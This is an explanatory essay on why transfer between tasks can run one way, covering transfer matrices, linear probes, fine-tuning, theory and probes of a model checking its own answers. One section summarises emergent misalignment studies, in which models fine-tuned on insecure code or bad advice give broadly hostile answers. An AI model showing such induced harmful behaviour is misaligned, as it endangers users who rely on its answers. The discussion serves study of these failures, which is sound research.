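# What asymmetric transfer between tasks reveals about shared internal mechanisms

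## What one-way transfer is and how it is measured

Transfer, in machine learning, is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another, and it is often stronger in one direction than the other. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a language model (a program that learns to write by predicting text) to predict whether the model would accept or reject its own answer on a second look. A classifier trained on a test of logical inference also worked well on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia questions did little better than chance on the inference test.

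One-way transfer interests researchers because it might reveal how a model's abilities are organized internally. If what a model learns for task A also helps with task B, but not the other way round, then perhaps one ability contains the other. Researchers might apply the same reasoning to values. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model behave badly in general, which might mean that the narrow habit is part of a broader disposition. Whether these inferences hold depends a good deal on what researchers transferred from one task to the other and how they measured the result.

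### The transfer matrix

The source task is the task on which researchers train a model or fit a classifier, and the target task is the one on which they then test it. Transfer is the change in performance on the target task that training on the source task causes. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, write it as

Δ = 100 × [score after training on the source − score before],

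with both scores taken on the target and running from 0 to 1, so that Δ comes out in percentage points. Transfer is asymmetric, or one-way, when transfer from A to B differs clearly from transfer from B to A, in size or in sign.

A transfer matrix lists these numbers for a set of tasks, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The diagonal holds the results where source and target are the same. Dymkiewicz and colleagues built one from four benchmarks in eleven languages, using each of the 44 task-language combinations as both source and target. Row averages show how good a donor each task is, and column averages how good a recipient. The two can differ for the same task. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was their strongest donor but their most fragile recipient.

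A measure of task similarity cannot replace the matrix, because it is the same in both directions. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) raise this objection to the common practice of choosing training data by its similarity to the target.

### What carries over

Three quite different things can pass from source to target, and each supports a different sort of conclusion.

One way to measure transfer is with a linear probe. As a network processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. One layer of the small model Gemma-3-4B produces 2,560 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and treats a high total as a "yes" to some question, such as whether the coming answer will be wrong. To test transfer, researchers choose the weights on the source task, freeze them,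 and apply them to activations from the target task. The network itself does not change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a high score means the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it, and that a low score may only mean the probe was too simple to find it.

Most probe studies report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scored 500 correct and 1,499 incorrect answers, and an AUROC of 0.693 means that the correct answer scored higher in about 69 per cent of the roughly 750,000 possible pairs. The chance level stays at 0.5 however rare the positive cases are. This was useful in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani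 and colleagues, 2026), which used medical question sets with error rates from 6 to 72 per cent. The baseline for a probe is therefore 0.5 instead of the score before training.

The effects of training can also carry over from one task to another. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset and changes the network's own parameters. Most experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a parameter matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) puts the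 number of trained parameters at 37.7 million. Training so few parameters makes large transfer matrices practical. Siboni and Rostami, for example, carried out 751 fine-tuning runs.

Fine-tuning can transfer harmful behaviour as well as skills. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate reached about 50 per cent. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or wrong examples. Here the source task is writing insecure code, the target task is answering ordinary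 questions, and a higher target score means more harmful answers.

Finally, researchers can carry over an intervention on the network's internals. An ablation removes a feature, a direction or a set of parameters to see which behaviours depend on it. If h is the list of activations and w the direction to remove, the network continues its computation with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which has no component left along w. Transfer in this case means finding w on task A and deleting it while the model does task B. The outcome can be perverse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that had become misaligned through bad medical advice. Deleting that model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate, but deleting the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate from 4.48 to 15.28. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment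 Models Share a Circuit?*, had a friendlier result with models trained on medical, financial and sporting advice: when they copied the output of certain attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) from one model to another, the effects were partly interchangeable.

### Comparing the two directions

Even after researchers measure transfer in both directions, there may be no single answer to which direction is stronger. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on task A and 40 per cent on task B, and researchers then fine-tune one copy on each task.

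| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80 | 40 |
| Trained on A | 95 | 52 |
| Trained on B | 86 | 60 |

Suppose training on task A raises the score on task B by 12 points, and training on B raises the score on A by 6. Other measures of transfer are just as reasonable as these raw gains. One compares the transferred score with the score from training directly on the target task. Another divides the gain from transfer by the gain from direct training. A third divides the gain from transfer by the headroom, which is the distance from the starting score to the ceiling of 100.

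| Yardstick | A to B | B to A | Stronger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 12 points | 6 points | A to B |
| Share of within-task score | 52/60 = 87% | 86/95 = 91% | B to A |
| Share of within-task gain | 12/20 = 60% | 6/15 = 40% | A to B |
| Share of headroom | 12/60 = 20% | 6/20 = 30% | B to A |

The share of the within-task score is the least informative of these, because it counts what the model could already do as transfer from the source. The share of the within-task gain seems the most relevant to questions about containment, since it compares what the model learned about the target from the source with what it learned from the target's own data. But this share also depends on the score from direct training on B, which has nothing to do with transfer. If that score had been 80 instead of 60, the share from A to B would fall to 30 per cent and the conclusion would reverse.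 The share can also make a small effect look large. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training on a benchmark in one language recovered roughly 62 per cent of the gain from training in the target language, but the average transfer was 1.25 points.

A ceiling of 100 is often unrealistic too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small networks to pool the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity that they had to infer along the way. After a change in the data, the share of variance that the probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score attainable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The simplest inputs alone scored 0.01 before the change and 0.09 after it. Between that floor and that ceiling, the probe recovered 78 per cent of the range before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the lower raw score did not show that the internal representation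 had got worse. Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for misbehaviour. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, observe that an open question about a risky financial decision leaves plenty of room for coherent bad advice, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves very little.

Many studies instead compare the transferred score with the source's within-task score, which can be very misleading. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical model that scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on each of two other kinds, a drop of 15 points both times. A model trained directly on the first of these other kinds would score 80, while one trained on the second would score only 70. In the second case, the transferred model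 outscores the model trained on that text, so the drop is due only to the text being harder.

Researchers also choose which baseline counts as zero. Siboni and Rostami divide a fixed total of 6,000 training examples among several sources and report the effect of each relative to an average source. A source with a negative entry in their matrix did worse than average but may still have helped.

Some asymmetries appear under all of these measures. If transfer helps in one direction and harms in the other, the pair looks one-way whether we use raw gains, shares of the within-task gain or shares of headroom, because dividing a gain by a positive number cannot change its sign. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pair, in which training on code raised a mathematics score by 9.4 points and training on mathematics lowered a code score by 1.05.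 The drop could be noise, since a score of about 21 per cent on a test of 2,000 items, the paper's usual size, has a sampling error of nearly a point. The error-detection probes also transfer better from inference to trivia than the reverse on every measure, with an AUROC of 0.934 from inference to trivia (0.986 within trivia) and 0.587 from trivia to inference (0.868 within inference).

### What a one-way result might mean

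Showing an asymmetry requires measuring transfer in both directions. The insecure-code experiment measures transfer from a narrow task to broad behaviour, so on its own it doesn't show whether training on broadly hostile answers would make a model's code insecure to the same degree, to a lesser degree or not at all. The ablation that backfired also needs the reverse test, in which the medical direction is deleted from the code model. Askin and colleagues test both directions by crossing three subject areas with four kinds of request, fine-tuning on each of the twelve combinations and testing on all of them. When both directions are measured, many pairs turn out to be roughly even. Of the 28 pairs of task types that Siboni and Rostami tested on their largest model, 14 showed no clear difference between the directions.

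Where a clear difference remains, several explanations are possible. The tasks may differ in difficulty or coverage, so that one source includes the cases that matter for the other but not the reverse. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a study of probes that predict how much more text a model will write, is consistent with this explanation. Probes fitted on natural-language data beat a constant guess on 29 of 44 other datasets, counted over three models, while probes fitted on artificial data such as counting exercises did so on 2 of 28.

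Transfer may be weaker in one direction because the source data is too small or too noisy to yield a good probe or a well-trained model. In one of the medical collections that Jafar and colleagues used, only eight of the 130 test answers were wrong. A probe fitted on that collection scored 0.479 on its own test set, slightly worse than guessing, while a probe fitted on the eight other collections scored 0.833.

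Mismatched formats may also interfere with transfer, because fine-tuning teaches a model patterns such as answer length and label frequency, and a pattern that suits one target can reduce performance on another. Krishna and colleagues found that code was better preparation for a set of mathematical word problems than a dataset of pure arithmetic (9.4 points against 3.64). They link this to length, since the arithmetic answers were much shorter than those the word problems require.

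On the nested reading, one task uses a proper subset of the internal features that the other uses. *Task2Box* (2024) models each task as a box, and transfer is perfect when the target's box lies inside the source's. Kumaran and colleagues also favour a nested account of their probes, but with transfer running from the smaller set of features to the larger. They suggest that the inference probe transferred because it picked up a general evaluative feature that the richer trivia representation also includes. Containment alone does not determine which direction should be stronger, because that depends on whether a probe or a training effect is being transferred.

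## Theoretical accounts of why transfer can run one way

Two tasks can share internal features without helping each other equally. A short calculation shows that when one task uses only some of the features that another uses, the probe from the task with fewer features often transfers better. For transfer through training, most theory instead predicts that the task with more features is the better source.

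### A worked example with two features

Suppose a network has two internal features, g and s, each a direction in its activations. In task A, the activations for wrong and right answers differ only along g, where their averages are 1.5 units apart. In task B, the averages are 1 unit apart along g and 3 units apart along s. In both tasks, individual examples vary around these averages with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 along each feature. Task A is then nested in task B. Here g could represent a general signal that an answer looks wrong, and s could represent knowledge specific to B's subject.

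Write δ for the differences between the two averages, so that δ is (1.5, 0) for task A and (1, 3) for task B. A probe with weights w gives an example with activations h the score w·h. If we draw one positive and one negative example at random, the gap between their scores has a mean of w·δ and a standard deviation of √2 ‖w‖, because each example contributes its own noise. The AUROC is the probability that this gap is above zero:

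AUROC = Φ( w·δ / (√2 ‖w‖) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With equal noise in every direction, the best probe for a task points along that task's own δ. The table gives the separation, which is the distance between the two averages as measured along the probe's direction (w·δ / ‖w‖), and the AUROC that follows from it.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Separation | AUROC |
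|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| B | B | √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 | 0.99 |
| A | B | 1 | 0.76 |
| B | A | 1.5 / 3.16 = 0.47 | 0.63 |

The probe from task A, the poorer task, transfers better because it relies only on g, which both tasks use. The probe from task B gives s three times the weight of g. In task A, s still varies from one example to the next, but that variation is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so most of what B's probe picks up is noise.

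### What decides the direction

The AUROCs in this example differ only because right and wrong answers lie further apart on task B than on task A, so the asymmetry is less closely tied to nesting than it looks. The probe from A achieves a separation of 1 out of a possible 3.16 on task B, and the probe from B achieves 0.47 out of a possible 1.5 on task A. Both shares are 32 per cent, and they have to be equal because each is the cosine of the angle between the two δ's.

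Nesting makes this more likely, because if both tasks had the same difference along g, adding s could only push B's averages further apart. But a strong enough signal in A outweighs this effect. If the averages in A lie 4 units apart along g instead of 1.5, the tasks are as nested as before, yet the probe from B now scores 0.81 on A, while the probe from A still scores 0.76 on B. An asymmetry can also appear without nesting. Suppose both tasks have a difference of 1 along g, A also has a private feature with a difference of 1, and B keeps its difference of 3 along s. Neither task's features contain the other's, but transfer from A to B gives 0.69 and transfer from B to A gives 0.59.

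The example also depends on s being active during task A. If s had the same value on every example in A, it would add the same constant to every score from B's probe. The ranking would depend on g alone, and the AUROC would be 0.86, the same as for A's own probe. The probe from A would still miss everything that s contributes to B. So with the same nesting of features, only the richer task's probe would transfer without loss.

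If the noise follows the same normal distribution in both tasks and there is enough data to fit both probes well, the probes should keep equal shares of the possible separation in the two directions. By the same conversion, the real probes of Kumaran and colleagues, which the example resembles, keep about 69 per cent from inference to trivia but 20 per cent from trivia to inference. Those two tasks must therefore differ in something besides the distance between right and wrong answers.

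### Noise in the source and in the target

Neuroscientists have found the same asymmetry in brain scans. They train a classifier on patterns of activity across voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) in one condition and test it in another. Eger and colleagues reported in 2009 that a classifier of numerical size trained on digits also worked on dot patterns, but one trained on dot patterns did not work on digits (recounted in van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019, *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*). They took this to support a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to the number of dots also respond to digits. This is the nested reading, and training on the condition with the smaller set of features again transfers better.

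Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck tested such explanations on simulated data, where they knew the true patterns. Each dataset had 900 voxels, 392 of which responded differently to two conditions, and 16 trials per condition. They first gave both datasets identical patterns and varied only the noise. Classifiers trained on the noisier data and tested on the cleaner data did better than those trained on the cleaner data and tested on the noisier data. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other.

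Their explanation is that clean data leave a wide gap between the classes, so any boundary in the gap separates them, and the one the classifier learns may work poorly on noisy data. The AUROC formula suggests a simpler reason, which probably explains part of the effect. Suppose two datasets share one pattern, but the class averages are 3 noise units apart in the clean data and 1 in the noisy data. A perfectly fitted probe would score 0.98 on the clean data and 0.76 on the noisy data, whichever dataset it was trained on. Comparing each transferred score with the target's own within-task score would remove that part of the asymmetry.

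In another set of simulations, the informative voxels of one dataset were a subset of the other's. When the subset was 20 per cent, the dataset with fewer informative voxels was the better source even when both had the same level of noise, so this nesting is enough to produce an asymmetry. However, I would not rely heavily on the description of the noise levels as the same.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck held the noise in each voxel constant, so a dataset with a fifth of the informative voxels also had a weaker overall signal, with its classes about 45 per cent (√0.2) as far apart. Nesting and signal strength therefore varied together. The researchers advise inferring that one set of informative voxels is a subset of the other only when the two datasets have similar noise levels, and always reporting transfer in both directions.

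### Why training should favour the richer source

Training differs from probing because a network can change how it uses its features. A network trained on task B has learned both g and s, and a little training on A would teach it to stop relying on s. A network trained only on A would have to learn s from the beginning. On this reasoning, learning the complex task first makes the simple one easier to learn.

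Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, build this expectation into a distance between tasks. They treat a task as a dataset D and measure the complexity of a model p by K(p), the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A good model for D keeps the sum

L(p) + β K(p)

as low as possible, where L(p) measures how badly p predicts the labels and β sets the price of complexity. Among the models that achieve the lowest sum, Achille and colleagues keep the simplest. The distance from one task to another is then

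d(D₁ → D₂) = max over p₁ of min over p₂ of K(p₂ | p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ range over these best models for D₁ and D₂, and K(p₂ | p₁) is the length of the shortest program that produces p₂ from p₁. In words, we start from the least convenient of the best source models and count how much more we must specify to reach the nearest of the best target models.

Suppose the source model takes 1,000 bits to describe and the target model takes 200, all of which are already part of the source model. The distance from source to target is then about zero, and the distance back is about 800. The sign of containment is that one distance is close to zero, however large the other is. We can learn very little about containment from the difference between the distances. K(p₂ | p₁) equals the joint complexity of the two models minus the complexity of p₁, and the joint complexity is the same in both directions.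 If each task has a single best model, the difference between the distances is therefore just the difference in complexity between the models. If the models shared nothing, the distances would be 200 and 1,000, and the difference would still be 800.

Achille and colleagues also prove that learning a combined task makes each part easy to learn. They merge two datasets and tag each input with its source. Given enough data from two fixed sources, the distance from the merged task to either part is, with high probability, no more than a constant, however complicated the parts are. This holds because a best model of the merged data must include a rule for each tag. Fixing the tag at 1 leaves a model of the first dataset, and the instruction to fix it is short.

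Without the tag, the result can fail, because a subset of a dataset can be more complicated than the whole. For example, a large dataset with random labels has no structure to learn, but selecting only the points whose labels happen to fit some intricate rule produces a subset with considerable structure. A model of the whole dataset doesn't make that subset easier to learn, so the ability learned from a training set need not include the ability learned from part of it.

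Nobody can compute K in general, so for real networks Achille and colleagues substitute the amount of information in the trained parameters. On image datasets, the resulting distance from a complex task such as CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) to a simpler one such as MNIST (handwritten digits) was always smaller than the distance back. This is weak support for the theory, because the practical distance is also the joint complexity of the two tasks minus the complexity of the source, which makes the distance from the more complex task smaller more or less by construction. They also report that the distance correlates with how easily fine-tuning succeeds, which is better evidence.

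Even so, the distance is only a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer. Achille and colleagues cite experiments in which a network trained on slightly blurred images could not learn the sharp versions through fine-tuning, although the two tasks are almost the same. Training changes the parameters in small steps and may not reach a good solution even when one is nearby. A failure to transfer may therefore result from the route training took, even if the abilities involved are the same.

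*Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) makes a related argument about coverage. It ranks a network's units by their importance to each task, and treats a source as close to a target if the source covers the units the target relies on. Extra units in the source do not increase the distance, so the distance is necessarily asymmetric. A symmetric measure would penalise a comprehensive source for mechanisms the target does not need. In the probe example, by contrast, the extra feature was the only thing that impaired transfer.

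It is not obvious which of these accounts fits a fine-tuned language model. The distance defined by Achille and colleagues measures how much more learning the target task requires, but most transfer matrices record the target score immediately after training on the source. A model that has learned to rely on s for task B may still rely on s when tested on A without further training, as a frozen probe does.

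### One-way transfer between tasks with the same solution

Neither extra features nor extra complexity is necessary for one-way transfer. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, show that it can arise between two tasks that have exactly the same correct rule. They measure the difficulty of transfer with a transfer exponent. Let E_P(h) be the excess error of a classifier h on task P, meaning its error rate minus the lowest error rate that any classifier in the chosen class achieves there. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from P to Q if, for some constant C, every classifier h in the class satisfies

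C · E_P(h) ≥ E_Q(h)^ρ.

This guarantees that the excess error on the target, Q, is at most (C · E_P(h)) to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, excess error on Q is at worst proportional to excess error on P. A larger ρ gives a weaker guarantee. If C is 1 and ρ is 3, for example, an excess error of 0.1 per cent on P allows one as high as 10 per cent on Q.

Their example uses single numbers between −1 and 1 as inputs. In both tasks, the correct label is "yes" above 0 and "no" below it, and each classifier is a cut-off. In task Q, the inputs are spread evenly over the whole range. In task P, they are spread evenly below 0, but above 0 their density grows with the square of the distance from 0, so very few lie just above 0. A classifier with its cut-off at 0.1 mislabels 10 per cent of the positive inputs in Q but only 0.1 per cent in P. In general, a cut-off at a positive value t mislabels a share t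 of the positive inputs in Q and t³ in P, so the exponent from P to Q is 3.

The exponent from Q to P is 1. A cut-off that is slightly too high does less harm on P than on Q, and a cut-off that is too low produces proportional errors on the two tasks. Data from Q locate the boundary accurately enough for both tasks, but data from P leave it uncertain in the region where Q has inputs whose classification depends on it.

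No symmetric distance can express this, because the example needs two numbers, 3 and 1. Common symmetric measures can also be far too pessimistic. One of them is the largest gap between a classifier's error rates on the two tasks. Suppose P spreads its inputs evenly from 0 to 2, Q spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5. A classifier's error on Q is then never more than twice its error on P, so both shrink towards zero together. But the largest gap is 0.25, which does not rule out a classifier from P remaining wrong on a quarter of Q however much data it had.

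Later the same year, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, used the exponent ρ to convert between source and target examples, with n source examples worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. With an exponent of 3, a million examples from P are worth about a hundred from Q. In the other direction, a million examples from Q are worth roughly a million from P.

The same paper also addresses transfer that harms in one direction and helps or does nothing in the other. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two tasks with noisy labels and the same best classifier, but one task has far more data than the other. Adding the large dataset to the small one leaves an expected excess error of at least 25 per cent on the small task, although training on the small dataset alone would have done well. Combining the data does no comparable harm to the large task. One-way harm is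 therefore not enough to show that two tasks require conflicting solutions, since it can occur even when they have the same best classifier.

The exponent can also fall below 1, in which case source data are worth more than the target's own. This happens when the source has more examples close to the boundary, or when its labels are cleaner, as when researchers use laboratory data to prepare for messy field data. Noisy source labels can raise the exponent. So label noise makes a dataset a worse source, while activation noise, as in the brain-scan simulations, mainly makes it a worse target.

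The exponent is a worst-case measure because the inequality must hold for every classifier in the class, including ones that no sensible training method would produce. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, credit it with avoiding the symmetry of earlier measures but find that this worst-case requirement makes its bounds overly pessimistic. The exponent establishes that one-way transfer between tasks with one solution is possible, but not how large an effect to expect in a trained language model.

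### Simulations with hard and easy tasks

In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022) studied typical rather than worst-case behaviour. They generated each input by mixing hidden features in random proportions, and set its label by a weighted vote over the same proportions. The number of hidden features determines how complex the dataset is. Their hard dataset had 400 hidden features, and their easy dataset had 100, which were somewhat altered versions of 100 of the hard dataset's features.

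They trained a two-layer network on 51,200 source examples, froze its first layer, and retrained only the last layer on the target. They compared it with a network with a random first layer and another trained entirely on the target. When target examples were scarce, transfer improved performance by more than 10 per cent from hard to easy and by about 5 per cent from easy to hard. They found a similar result with images of handwritten letters, where the hard task was to sort the whole alphabet into two groups and the easy task was to sort only some of the letters. The gains were about 10 per cent from hard to easy and 5 per cent from easy to hard.

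Coverage of the target's features seems a better explanation for the difference than headroom. If headroom were the cause, the easy target would have gained less, because its error was lower under every method, but it gained more. In further simulations, Gerace and colleagues left the shared features unaltered and kept the two tasks' combined feature count at 500. The same 100 features are then shared whether transfer runs from 400 features to 100 or from 100 to 400. They are all the features the easy target needs but only a quarter of those the hard target needs. The gain from transfer was again smaller when the target was the more complex task.

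These tasks are nested by design, and the richer one is the better source, the opposite of the result in the probe example. This is largely because the retrained last layer can discard whatever the target does not need. However, the task that uses fewer features is always the easier one in these simulations, so they cannot separate the effect of containment from that of difficulty.

### Reasoning from asymmetry back to structure

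Nesting predicts one-way transfer under fairly ordinary conditions, but so do differences in coverage, complexity and noise, so an asymmetry does not by itself show that two tasks are nested. How strongly it supports nesting depends on how common asymmetries are among tasks that are not nested. Siboni and Rostami found a clear difference between directions in half of their 28 pairs. If few of those pairs were nested, then about half of non-nested pairs show an asymmetry, and finding one could at most double the odds that a given pair is nested.

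A prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence, particularly if a more mundane explanation predicted a different result. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, a study of brain activity, sets up such a comparison. It tests the theory that the brain processes an unnoticed stimulus in stages that also occur when the stimulus is noticed, and that conscious perception adds something further. If so, a classifier trained on brain activity from unnoticed stimuli should also work on noticed ones. The more mundane explanation is that noticed stimuli were easier to decode only because the classifier had more examples of them. If that is right, and the brain codes the two kinds differently, a classifier trained on unnoticed stimuli should decode those more easily than noticed ones.

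Researchers can sometimes also check for containment directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the circuits, or sets of internal connections, that a language model uses for a task on rarer and more common inputs. On one task, the circuits for rarer inputs were larger and contained the connections of the circuits for common inputs. They also transferred better, by 4.7 percentage points in one model and 20.4 in another. On a second task, transfer was stronger from common inputs to rarer ones in four of five models. The circuits for rarer inputs were not systematically larger on this task, so the asymmetry appeared without the size difference that had seemed to explain it on the first.

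## Probe studies of error detection across tasks

Kumaran and colleagues found one-way transfer from inference to trivia, which resembles the example with features g and s. Whether nesting explains it depends on how they ran the experiment, especially on what the probes predict. The probes predict the model's own yes-or-no verdict on its answer, and that verdict is often wrong.

### How the model checks its own answers

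The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The model first gives a short answer without reasoning and rates its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then receives the question and its own answer in a new prompt and judges whether the answer is correct, replying Y or N. Finally, it reads this verdict and answers the question again. Kumaran and colleagues ran the procedure on 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They repeated it on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

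The probes used activations from the line break directly after the answer in the second prompt. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to verify, which comes later. If a probe can predict the verdict from them, the model has already assessed the answer before it reaches the request. On trivia, a probe at layer 30 of 62 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best AUROC without activations was 0.908, from a predictor that combined the model's stated confidence, the probability it had given to its answer, and whether the answer was right.

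Gemma answered 75.5 per cent of the trivia questions correctly at the first attempt. When it checked its answers, it accepted 98 per cent of the right ones but also 68 per cent of the wrong ones, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would still miss most of the errors. The actual probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma preferred Y to N, and at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

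### Transfer between inference and trivia

Kumaran and colleagues tested transfer in both directions for the verdict probes and for probes trained to predict whether the model's second answer would be right.

| The probe predicts | Within trivia | Within inference | Inference to trivia | Trivia to inference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.934 | 0.587 | 0.132 |
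| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| Successful correction, all wrong answers | 0.752 | 0.811 | 0.719 | 0.627 | 0.069 |
| Successful correction, wrong answers that the model changed | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.477 | 0.547 | 0.027 |

The verdict probes show the same one-way pattern when every answer in the test is wrong, so the asymmetry does not come from telling right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the standard error of the 0.587 at about 0.01. The trivia probe therefore carries some information about inference verdicts, and luck in the choice of test items cannot explain the gap between the two directions. Control probes fitted on the third token of the question did not transfer (0.45 to 0.53).

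Probes for successful correction seem to transfer moderately well when tested on all wrong answers, probably because they again detect the model's verdict on its answer. A model can only correct an answer by changing it, and it mostly changes the answers it has rejected. On trivia, Gemma changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 per cent of those it had accepted. The strength of its verdict therefore predicts successful correction fairly well among all wrong answers (0.740), but hardly at all among those it changed (0.531).

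Among the changed answers, transfer in both directions is less than one and a half standard errors from chance. Little transfer could be expected from the trivia probe, which was weak even on trivia. But the inference probe scored 0.862 on its own task, and its performance on trivia was still not clearly different from chance. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of correction draw on different knowledge, since the model's ability to replace a wrong trivia answer depends on which facts it has stored, while its ability to relabel a pair of sentences does not.

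### Is the inference signal nested in the trivia signal?

Kumaran and colleagues favour a nested account, in which trivia verdicts include the general evaluative feature that the inference probe detected, but the trivia probe is "too task-specific to generalise".

The cosine in the table measures how closely the weights of the two probes line up, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. With 5,376 activations per token, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so 0.132 is a real but small overlap. This is consistent with a shared feature, but it can't support nesting in particular, because the cosine is the same whichever probe comes first.

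A probe with so little overlap can still reach 0.934 on trivia if trivia activations vary much more along the shared part of the weights than along the rest, because then even nearly perpendicular probes rank the examples in a similar order. If inference activations vary less along the shared part, the trivia probe would do badly on inference. The asymmetry would then reflect both how strongly each task drives a common feature and which features each task uses.

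The tasks also differ in several ways unrelated to richness. Gemma almost never changed its answer on two of the three MNLI categories (0.8 per cent of entailment items and 3.3 per cent of contradictions), so Kumaran and colleagues used only the 3,395 neutral items. On these, the model accepted 54.7 per cent of its right answers and 33.9 per cent of its wrong ones, so about 54 per cent of its inference verdicts were "no", compared with about 9 per cent on trivia. A different rate of "no" does not in itself affect AUROC, but Gemma's rejections were also less accurate on inference, where about half of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with about five in six on trivia.

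The inference probe was therefore fitted to verdicts that had little to do with correctness. On trivia, it may be detecting something closer to a general tendency to answer "no" than a general ability to detect errors. The two tasks would still share that tendency, though it is a much less interesting feature to share.

Confidence could explain the weak transfer from trivia to inference. The model's stated confidence predicted its trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.800 but its inference verdicts with only 0.534. If the trivia probe relies heavily on confidence, it should fail on a task where confidence barely predicts the verdict. This is compatible with nesting, with confidence in the role of s, but "richer" would then mean only that trivia verdicts also depend on confidence.

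The form of the answers might also matter. An MNLI answer is one of three words, while a trivia answer can be any name, place or date, and the activations just after it will vary accordingly. A trivia probe can exploit these differences, perhaps by detecting whether the answer is obscure, but the same differences would be useless on MNLI. Some evidence suggests that the trivia probe is specific to the answers it was fitted on. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma to check wrong answers that GPT-4o had written to questions from the same trivia dataset. On the fairly obvious ones, the probe fitted on Gemma's own answers scored 0.84, whereas a probe fitted on those wrong answers scored 0.985.

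For the inference task, Kumaran and colleagues leave unclear whether "neutral" refers to the correct label or to the model's answer. If it refers to the correct label, every right answer is the word "neutral" and every wrong answer is a different word, so a probe could partly learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by the word alone. The result for wrong answers only is less affected by this problem.

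### One model and one kind of probe

The transfer result comes from one layer of one model. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the trivia experiments, but not the inference experiments, on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. This is a serious limitation, because transfer between the same datasets can vary widely from model to model, so a one-way result could easily be specific to the model tested. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness probes within three datasets and between them in both directions, using three small models, and compared each probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common class. Within a dataset, the Llama probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points, and they kept 81 per cent of that advantage when transferred. At their best, the Gemma probes had the largest advantage within a dataset, but when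 transferred they did worse than the baseline on average, as did the Qwen probes.

Weak transfer from trivia to inference may also reflect the limits of a single linear direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that linear probes fitted on TriviaQA missed information about correctness in other datasets that a small neural network trained on the same activations could use. In one model with 2,304 activations per token, the network still transferred to PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, when its input was reduced to 256 dimensions, but not when it was reduced to 16 or fewer. Its performance on TriviaQA held up much better, so the dimensions that matter for transfer need not be those that matter most for the source task.

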